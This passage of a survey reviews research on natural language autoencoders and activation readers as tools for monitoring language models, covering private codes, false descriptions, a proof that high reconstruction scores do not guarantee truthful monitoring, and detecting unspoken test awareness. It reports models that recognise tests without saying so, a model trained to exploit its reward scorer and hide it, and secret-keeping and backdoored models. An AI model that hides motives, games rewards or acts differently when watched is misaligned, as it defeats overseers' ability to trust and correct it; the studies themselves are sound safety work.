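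Chalnev recorded activations just before a model answered multiplication problems with two-digit answers. A probe identified the answer's first digit every time, but the descriptions never contained the exact answer, and only 52% contained its first digit. Some of those matches were probably luck, because the descriptions mostly mentioned numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15 regardless of the problem. A description can therefore be specific enough to pick out one activation among a thousand and still omit a fact that a probe can easily recover.

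Descriptions don't always become more useful as FVE rises. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen 3 8B for 500 rounds. Scores on all their tests of the descriptions improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at identifying when a book was written or how the model might have solved a mathematics problem. They suggest that details that help reconstruction may displace those that matter to an auditor. Comparisons of FVE between models are similarly unreliable. Of the three Claude NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of five tests of its descriptions.

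These scores also come from unusually favorable conditions. The two halves of an NLA are trained together for this one purpose, and they can use hundreds of tokens for a single vector. A model writing an ordinary message may have to cover a whole task in the same number of tokens, for a reader who wasn't trained with it.

### Private codes, false claims and edited descriptions

A verbalizer and reconstructor that are trained together could develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader would miss. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or reordered them before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. It fell much more when they condensed a description to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions,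 but those changes also remove ordinary information.

This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or word order. A code based on subject matter could still work after all three changes. For instance, if the verbalizer mentioned a king whenever a text was formal, a French paraphrase would still mention the king.

Many descriptions also contain false statements. One description from the NLA for Opus 4.6 attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the original texts. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a historical source that was not in the passage. The rate of false claims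 was substantial and stayed roughly constant during training.

Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting an irrelevant one, so a false detail can still help rebuild the vector. This is one reason critics such as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, deny that a good reconstruction makes a description true.

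True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to repeated themes than to single statements. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final training stage in which a judge model rewarded true statements and penalized false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

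Editing a description can show whether its content relates to what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors. The difference between the two vectors gave them a direction for steering the model's activation.

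When the added direction was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, instead of adding a direction, had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The steering may have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, an edit that named no number for the model to repeat, and steered with the difference. This produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction.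 However, the original behavior depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Arithmetic on activations is further evidence that descriptions change systematically with the vector. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took the activations for three words of an analogy, such as "king", "man" and "woman", and calculated king − man + woman. Across four open models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions of the combined vector contained the fourth word, here "queen", and almost none contained the subtracted word. When descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the fourth, descriptions of the combined vector still contained it 77% to 82% of the time.

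### Signs that a model recognizes a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't put into words. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A grading model then checked whether each description referred to a test, and one that did was enough to count the whole transcript as showing evaluation awareness. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

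This measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts for test awareness on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. The measure also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

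In the blackmail scenario, by contrast, the text showed awareness of being tested more often than the NLA descriptions did. The method samples only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, so it can easily miss the passage where the model mentions the test. Sampling can't fully explain the difference, though, because even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage did not mention a test.

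Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cannot check these results against what the model really believes, so they tested whether the measure moves in the expected direction. On six evaluations, the measured rate rose when they steered the activations towards awareness and fell when they steered away from it. When they rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to look more like real use, the rate fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within the noise.

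These tests support comparisons between conditions, but they don't calibrate the measure, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The rate is also very sensitive to occasional mistakes, because one description in 50 is enough for a transcript to be counted as showing awareness. If 0.5% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, independently of one another, about 22% of transcripts would be counted. The low rates in ordinary use suggest that such mistakes are rare there, but they may be more common on text that resembles a benchmark.

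It is also unclear what the descriptions detect. One that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted as evidence that the model was aware of being tested reads "Consistent with swebench task format". A model might recognize a benchmark's format without concluding that someone is testing it. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that tracks how artificial a prompt looks would also change under the same manipulations.

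### Models that answer questions about activations

An NLA describes an activation without being told what to mention, while other readers answer a question that the researcher chooses. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model on activations paired with questions and answers. The answers come from instructions that the researchers wrote. For example, they might tell a model to talk like a pirate, record its activations during a conversation, and train the reader to answer questions about the assistant's manner.

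*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this training to about a million examples. It added yes/no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task in which the reader predicts the words before or after an activation. The resulting *activation oracle* accepts one or more activations and any question in plain language.

An oracle can often do well by recovering nearby text from the activation and answering from that, a shortcut known as *text inversion*. In two tests, the answer wasn't in the text. The first used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In the second, researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only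 a person's name. When asked about the person's favorite food, country and other attributes, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

Activation oracles often give wrong answers, and they aren't trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to be proved wrong, and that when asked for more detail, they confidently make things up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that better training conversations and the use of activations from several layers and positions improve the oracles somewhat.

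A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle might say yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Without them, the researchers would hardly have known what to ask. However, an NLA may never mention the property a researcher cares about.

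Both kinds of reader are language models that can make inferences of their own. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of the work by Karvonen and colleagues, gives the example of a model whose activations represent several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion itself. An oracle might combine the clues and report that the user is Irish, which could make the measured codification loss negative.

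Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen 3 8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. The model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the original text, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The activations may hold knowledge that the model fails to use when asked directly, or the verbalizer may have learned to make the inference itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, read only the original text and did much better than Qwen did with either the text or the descriptions.

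Descriptions have also helped with audits of a whole model. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, an AI auditor with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

These methods have been less helpful for predicting behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's response. The agent did no better with NLAs or activation oracles than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit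 changed the response.

### Information that may not fit into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an activation may hold information that no verbalizer can express. Their example is a model with a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. Such a model may be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can find it in the activations. An NLA might miss the trigger too, because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the same model. They don't know how much this limits NLAs, but it did not appear to obstruct their audits.

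Information missing from a description may still be possible to put into words. Chalnev's descriptions were almost useless for identifying a text's language, even though the languages have names and a probe could tell them apart. The decoder had been trained only on English. After Chalnev added text in other languages to the training data, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 78.5%, still far below the probe's 99.5%. Much of the apparent limit had therefore come from the training.

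Bazzani and Mossing suggest three other reasons why a description might omit something. The activation may not contain it, mentioning it may do little to improve the reconstruction, or the verbalizer may not yet have learned to report it. In their tests, recovery of secret words and injected concepts kept improving for most of the training, which suggests the verbalizer was still learning. Detection of whether a misleading hint had changed an answer stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and changes to the method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, in which case a better description would not recover it.

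## Whether a good reconstruction shows that the words are true

An NLA's reconstruction score measures how closely the reconstructed vector matches the original. It doesn't measure whether the description used to reconstruct it is true, so a false description can earn a high score if the reconstructor still produces the right vector from it.

Šekrst and Geld explain this by distinguishing between using a description to identify an activation and using it to explain what the activation does in the model. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it reflects a decision to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the vector. In that case, deleting the second half would not change the score, and replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social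 class might not either. If the second half does affect the score, it does so because its wording changes the rebuilt vector, whether or not the claim is true.

### A proof with two swapped words

Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that people will learn the truth from an NLA's descriptions.

As a toy example, suppose a customer-service model has one activation for a customer who wants a refund and another for a customer who wants a repair. An NLA describes both correctly. Someone then swaps the words "refund" and "repair" in everything the verbalizer writes, and makes the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text:

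| Activation | Original description | Description after the swap | Rebuilt vector, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | "The customer wants a refund" | "The customer wants a repair" | Refund |
| Repair | "The customer wants a repair" | "The customer wants a refund" | Repair |

The rebuilt vectors are the same in both versions, so the FVE is also the same. But anyone who reads the swapped descriptions as ordinary English will be wrong about both customers.

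The proof covers every relabelling $\sigma$ that turns each text into a different text without merging any two. If AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor, the relabelled pair gives

$$(\text{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \text{AV}) = \text{AR} \circ \text{AV}$$

where $\circ$ means doing the step on its right first. The relabelling cancels out. A reconstruction score depends only on the whole round trip, so it stays the same under every relabelling, while what a human reader learns does not.

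The proof doesn't show that real NLAs swap words. Denamganaï notes that among NLAs that training produces, better reconstruction could still go along with more truthful text. A wholesale swap is unlikely in practice because the warm start, rather than the score, ties the verbalizer to ordinary English.

### An NLA that learned from false descriptions

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested what happens when the warm start is bad. They trained two NLAs on Qwen 2.5 7B. For one, Claude wrote the usual summaries of each text. For the other, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

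After the warm start, the NLA that had learned from false statements had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal one. Reinforcement learning raised these scores to 0.68 and 0.70. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims in their descriptions of 1,000 new texts. It judged 0.7% of the first NLA's claims to be true of the text, and 7.6% of the normal one's. The normal NLA had started at 21%, so its claims became less accurate as its reconstructions improved.

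Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. One is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA that learned only from the paragraph about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn.

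A further experiment fits both explanations. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to all of Claude's normal summaries. Reinforcement learning removed it from the descriptions in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training creates less pressure to remove it.

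These NLAs are small and had little training data. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 was far more accurate: 64% of its claims about themes were true, as were 28% of those about names and other entities and 24% of those about details. But its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so ranking the NLAs by FVE would have put the less accurate ones above it.

### Flipping one claim at a time

A high score for a whole description doesn't show which of its claims contributed. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested claims one by one. The audit changes a single claim to a false alternative, such as "Paris" to "Rome", and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes:

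$$\Delta(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here $r$ is the reconstruction score, $z$ is the description and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with claim $c$ flipped. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the reconstruction depends on that claim.

On a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, reconstruction was good (0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related control where the activation did encode a topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. If the flip test misses claims at the same rate, the true share would still be below 10%. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the general subject rather than on particular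 facts.

Probes also recovered specific facts from these activations much less accurately than they recovered the general subject. Dingeto concludes that most of the missing specifics were never in the activation. If so, the verbalizer would be inventing details rather than losing them when it converts the activation to text.

A false claim can also matter to the reconstruction. Dingeto trained small NLAs on texts made from fixed templates, so the correct content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in which false wording helped rebuild the activation. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that mattered fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Changing the reconstructor can therefore expose a code that the NLA's own score does not reveal.

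### More useful and less accurate

In the original NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. But when Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose during training. The index correlated with the FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Since the FVE also rose during training, the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes the errors.

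A judge model that read only the descriptions also got better at telling apart closely related texts that differed in the property in question. For the four released NLAs for open models, the judge could identify properties of the source text 79% to 86% of the time and pick its true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

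Lek and colleagues also identify a blind spot in the score, which can give no credit for true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, as a vector of length one. The reconstructor has to guess a single vector $u$, also of length one. If $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description, the expected error is $2 - 2\,\mu \cdot u$, and the best possible guess gives

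$$\min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

The four directions average to zero, so the error with no description is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, which is one bit of information. But left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer receives no reward for the word.

### The right conversation but the wrong details

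Someone monitoring a model needs descriptions that help them reject false accounts of it. Denamganaï tested this with lineups built from about 95 real conversations for each of two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. A language model wrote a short true account of each conversation, then made up to eight false accounts by changing one or two claims, for instance turning a story about "reality-shifting" into one about time travel. Readers had to rank the true account above the false ones using the NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation, the activation itself, or the transcript.

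Some lineups give away the answer, because the rivals resemble one another. Denamganaï therefore ran every reader again with evidence from a different conversation and calculated the *gain*:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_{\text{shuffled}}}{1 - A_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

$A$ is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account. For Qwen, a judge model scored 0.615 with the right descriptions and 0.563 with the wrong ones. The right descriptions raised its score by 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%.

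In an easier version, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. For Qwen, all but one of the readers that used the description or the activation had gains of 58% to 74%. With the close rivals, the gains were much smaller:

| Reader (Qwen 2.5 7B) | Gain | Gain with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model with the transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Judge model with the NLA's description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
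| NLA's own reconstructor with the description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

For Gemma, the judge gained about 25% from the descriptions. Rewording matters because the rival accounts copy most of the true account's phrasing. Most of the reconstructor's and the probe's gains disappeared when the wording changed, so they seem to have come from the wording.

The descriptions thus identify a conversation but are a poor guide to which details are true. Private codes don't explain this, because Gemma's reconstructor did about as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did. But only part of the gap between 12% and nearly 100% is codification loss. The probe's weak result suggests that a single activation near the end of a conversation may not hold many of these details in easily readable form, which agrees with Dingeto's finding. The transcript's score is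 also somewhat inflated, because Denamganaï kept only rivals that another judge had rejected after reading the same transcript.

### A hint that the descriptions leave out

Denamganaï's second experiment concerned whether a hint caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript alone. As in the earlier hint tests, a hint counted as the cause if the model chose the hinted option with the hint but a different option without it. Unlike in those tests, the models wrote no reasoning. In control cases, the same hint pointed to the option the model had already chosen without it. In both cases, the transcript shows a hint followed by the hinted answer, so only the run without a hint distinguishes the two cases.

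A linear probe could distinguish the two cases from the activation just before the answer. On MMLU, its AUC was 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. Knowledge of the correct answers may explain some of this performance, since the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option and the control hints usually pointed to a right one. But where every hint pointed to a wrong option, the AUC for Qwen was 0.84, though with so few cases the plausible range was 0.67 to 0.96.

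None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no reader of them gained more than 8%. This is a much clearer case of codification loss than the lineups, because the probe shows that the information was available in the state. At least in this task, activations also hold some information about what the model would have done without a hint, though Bazzani and Mossing suggested that they may hold little. However, Denamganaï chose the position where the probe worked best out of nine, and a description of another position might have mentioned the hint.

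### Descriptions that may only repeat the input

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the model's internal state. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined two older methods for turning activations into text. One was the trained reader from *LatentQA*. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a prompt for an untrained copy of the model. The tests asked for facts about something named in the input, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activations:

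| Average accuracy over six kinds of fact | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reader with activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes with activations | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model with the text alone | 64% | 68% |

The trained reader could have been doing the same thing indirectly, by reconstructing the input text from the activations (text inversion). To see whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a model to do the reconstruction and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstructed text. This two-step method did about as well as the trained reader on most of the six kinds of fact.

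In tests, when a reader knew something that the model it was reading did not, the reader often reported its own knowledge instead. For example, if the reader has learned where Alice comes from and the other model hasn't, the reader may name her country anyway, and nobody can tell from the answer whose knowledge it is.

These results show that many tests can't determine whether such readers ignore what is specific to a model's state. The same objection applies to NLAs, because their verbalizers first learn to write summaries of the input. A summary would be enough to identify the right conversation in Denamganaï's lineups.

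### The same text with different states

A better test keeps the text the same and changes the model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used 12 secret-word models like those in the tests of activation oracles. They trained three versions of each of four open models, one to conceal "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They then applied the NLA released for each original model to its secret-keeping versions without retraining it, so the verbalizer had never encountered those versions.

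The three versions of each model read identical prompts, which contained none of the secret words. The descriptions of a version's activations included that version's secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another version's word at 2.8% at most. The input text and the verbalizer's knowledge were the same for all three versions, so the difference must have come from the activations.

This answers Li and colleagues' objection for this kind of information. It doesn't show that the other claims in the same descriptions are true. A single word that training has made central to a model's behavior is also probably easier to detect than a plan or a motive. In another test, the descriptions mentioned a malicious instruction 13 to 66 times more often at positions inside the instruction than outside it. This is weaker evidence about the model's state because the instruction is in the text.

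The secret words also show a problem with measuring accuracy against the input. If a description correctly reports "moon", Lek and colleagues' measure would count that as an error because the text doesn't support it. High rates of unsupported claims are good evidence that NLAs misreport their input, but a claim absent from the text could still be a correct report of the state.

### Training for truer descriptions

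Researchers have tried changing the reward, the verbalizer's input and the model under study. To fix the blind spot in the score, Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and trained it to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a noisy copy might be equally close to "right" and "up". The word "horizontal" then rules out "up" and reduces the error, so the verbalizer gets credit for it. They call this method Flow-NLA. It lowered the share of unsupported claims on all three models, while the descriptions remained about as useful:

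| Model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims were still unsupported. The new reward pays for information about the activation, and false wording can still carry some.

Bazzani and Mossing's short final stage, which rewards true claims directly, had little effect on most of their other tests, but it made the NLA worse at reporting concepts they had injected into the activations. An injected concept isn't in the text, so a judge that checks claims against the text might teach the verbalizer not to mention it.

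They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a summary of the activations from earlier positions. The original NLA had found some secret words more reliably in early layers than in the layer it was trained on, so some of what it missed was in other layers. Together, the changes improved results on most of their tests, although long training still lowered some scores.

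Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. The training fits small linear classifiers to predict those facts and adjusts the model's weights to make the predictions more accurate. In the template experiments, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time, but a separate probe could check the claims. Dingeto also edited descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty for lying, but the probe still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95. Without the special training, the probe did no better than chance. The method works only for facts chosen in advance, and only a developer who can train the model can use it.

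### Tests that show a description reports the state

A description that reports nothing beyond the text can still have a high FVE, summarize the input faithfully and match the right conversation. Better evidence comes from cases where the text is the same but the model's internal state differs in a known way, as with the secret words. The hint experiment comes close to this because its paired transcripts look alike and the run without the hint provides the ground truth. The descriptions passed the secret-word test but failed the hint test.

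Passing such a test shows that a description depends on the state, but not that it correctly explains what the state does. Šekrst and Geld argue that researchers have to intervene to show that. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the US state that contains Dallas and found a pattern in its activations that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The replacement would probably not have produced that answer if the original pattern had nothing to do with Texas.

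The edits that changed "reward" to "penalty" in an NLA's descriptions are also interventions. Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show that the state influences the model's choice. But the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and each would respond to the edit in the same way.

Denamganaï proposes combining these approaches by steering a model into two different states while leaving the transcript unchanged, then asking readers to choose between accounts of its state. A reader using the transcript alone would do no better than chance. Researchers would also have to confirm by other means that the steering had produced the intended state. All of this works for states that researchers create themselves. Šekrst and Geld point out that if a hidden motive arose in ordinary training, there may be no independent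 record to check the description against.

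## How much a second model recovers from a first model's message

Models that pass work to each other usually haven't been trained together, unlike the two halves of an NLA. One model writes instructions, a summary or an explanation, and the second has to work from that text. To measure how much the second model recovers, researchers give it a task that depends on the message, such as reproducing the first model's judgments or predicting its next answer.

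### Recovering a rule from its labels

Spangher and colleagues studied 1,270 concepts that people use to judge texts in eight fields, including humor, news and peer review. One example is whether a joke ends with a surprise. Their test, the *reconstruction bottleneck*, has three steps:

1. The sender reads a prompt that describes the concept and labels a set of texts yes or no.
2. The receiver reads 30 of these texts with their labels, but not the prompt, and writes a prompt that it thinks would produce the same labels.
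3. The sender labels new texts twice, once with the original prompt and once with the receiver's.

*Recovery* is the mutual information between the two sets of labels. Suppose there are 100 new texts and each prompt labels 50 of them yes. The two prompts agree on 80 texts, 40 yes and 40 no, and the 20 disagreements split evenly. The earlier formula for a fair yes/no fact then gives

$$1 + 0.8\,\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\,\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

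Perfect agreement would give 1 bit. Agreement on 80% of the texts would give only slightly more than a quarter of a bit, because unrelated labels would already agree on half of them.

The receiver can't recover more information than the entropy of the sender's own labels. If the sender answers yes to 15% of texts, the maximum is 0.61 bits, and if it always gives the same answer, there is nothing to recover. A receiver that reversed every label would also get the maximum score. Spangher and colleagues found that reversed labelings made up 8% of the cases they examined but only 1.3% of the total information.

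They also tried simpler tests. Comparing the two prompts directly gives a receiver credit for using the right vocabulary, even if it can't apply the rule. Asking the receiver to choose the original prompt from a list is also a poor test. In one check, they replaced the sender's labels with those of an unrelated rule, such as whether a text is long. Llama 3.1 8B still chose the original concept from four options 45% of the time, compared with 47% with the real labels. It was apparently choosing whichever concept seemed plausible for the texts. The same swap reduced recovery from 0.044 bits to 0.013, so the reconstruction bottleneck depends on the labels.

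High recovery doesn't show that the receiver found the intended concept. For example, if the sender wrongly treats every joke that contains a question as ironic, a receiver that infers "contains a question" will score high on recovery.

### A ceiling, a floor and a search for better prompts

To learn what a good score looks like, Spangher and colleagues planted simple rules that a program can check, such as "This text contains at least one question mark". Receivers with 1 billion parameters recovered these rules no better than chance, and those with 14 billion or more reached an AUC of about 0.80, short of a perfect 1.0. To set a baseline, the researchers shuffled the labels in one control and withheld the labeled texts in another. They count recovery only when the score exceeds both controls.

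Recovery is typically low. When Llama 3.3 70B acted as both sender and receiver, it recovered an average of 0.043 bits over 449 concepts. With balanced labels, that would mean agreeing on about 62 texts in 100. The average is low partly because the model labeled every new text "no" for 121 of these concepts.

A poor prompt could also cause low recovery, so Spangher and colleagues developed a search for better prompts. It collects *units*, short instructions such as "no filler words" that change how a model performs. These come from the web, a language model's suggestions and runs of GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. The search adds units that raise the score and later removes any that are unnecessary.

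They then estimate how many units the search has missed, using a method for estimating how many species live in an area. If independent samples keep turning up the same units, few are left to find. With $S$ different units found, $f_1$ of them once and $f_2$ of them twice, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = S + \frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

If a search finds 100 units, 40 of them once and 19 twice, the estimated total is 139. A curve fitted to the gains so far then predicts how much the 39 missing units would add.

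The resulting prompts beat GEPA's on four of six benchmarks, by up to 14%. But they are the best only among the prompts the search can reach. For one benchmark, the estimated number of units was 337 when a small model suggested them and 1,061 when a frontier model did.

### Concepts that level off

Spangher and colleagues then asked whether more capable models transmit concepts better. They tested 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters and ranked them by capability, measured by how well they did on 240 judgments that a program can check. For each concept, they fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the models' scores. If the S-shaped curve fitted better, they treated the scores as having levelled off and compared the curve's ceiling with the score for the planted rules.

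| Group | Concepts | Score of the most capable models | Type of concept that is unusually common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already transmitted | 321 | 0.75 | Local patterns, such as a setup and punchline |
| Still improving | 884 | 0.68 | Whole-text structure, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Levelling off below the planted rules | 65 | 0.52 | Identity and social groups, such as a comedian's persona |

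Concepts about identity and social groups make up 23% of the 65, compared with 6% of the rest. Of the 65, 41 are about humor, 13 about news homepages, nine about peer review and two about creative writing. Spangher and colleagues connect these concepts with *collective tacit knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins's term for knowledge people have from belonging to a community. The 884 may not all become transmissible, because "still improving" means only that the straight line fitted better. For 99% of them, the ceiling can't be located from the data.

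According to the appendix of Spangher and colleagues' paper, each model labeled texts using the concept's definition, and its score in the table is how closely those labels matched the other models' average labels, after a correction for inconsistency. No receiver reconstructed a prompt, so the scores don't measure recovery from the reconstruction bottleneck. The paper presents these results as limits on what words can convey, even with the best prompts, but when scores on a concept level off, they show only that models stop converging on it as they become more capable.

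With Llama 3.3 70B, recovery averaged 0.076 bits for the 65 concepts, about the same as the 0.078 bits for 65 matched concepts from the other groups. The count of 65 depends on how capability is measured, since two other ways of building the scale from the same tests gave 12 and 273. When Spangher and colleagues fitted the curves separately on each half of the test texts, only 15 of the 65 levelled off in both.

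They tested several other explanations for the plateau. Giving the receiver 90 labeled texts instead of 30 did not raise recovery. GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, scored above the planted rules on none of the 65 concepts, but it did so on only one of the 65 matched concepts, so this test hardly distinguishes the groups. GPT-5.6 also agreed less with the other models on the planted rules, where it was more accurate than they were, so agreement with weaker models is a poor measure of a stronger one.

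The humor concepts had been tested on short jokes from Reddit, but a one-line joke can't show a persona that a comedian has built up over many pieces. When published humor pieces replaced the jokes, recovery with Qwen 2.5 14B rose by 0.066 bits for the humor concepts whose recovery had levelled off, while matched concepts did not improve. Llama 3.3 70B showed a similar gain, though the difference from the matched concepts was less certain. Words may therefore be able to convey many of these concepts when the texts contain what the words refer to.

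People often agree about the concepts that level off. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of those (76%). On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators reached 0.72 on whom a dark-humor meme targets, but comedians reached only 0.19 on whether a joke is original. The other two groups had 679 concepts with such studies, and people agreed poorly on 53% of them.

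The comparison is loose because many of the studies measured only a related concept. The highest agreement also came mostly from trained annotators with written instructions, which suggests that the training and instructions conveyed much of the concept to them.

### Examples instead of definitions

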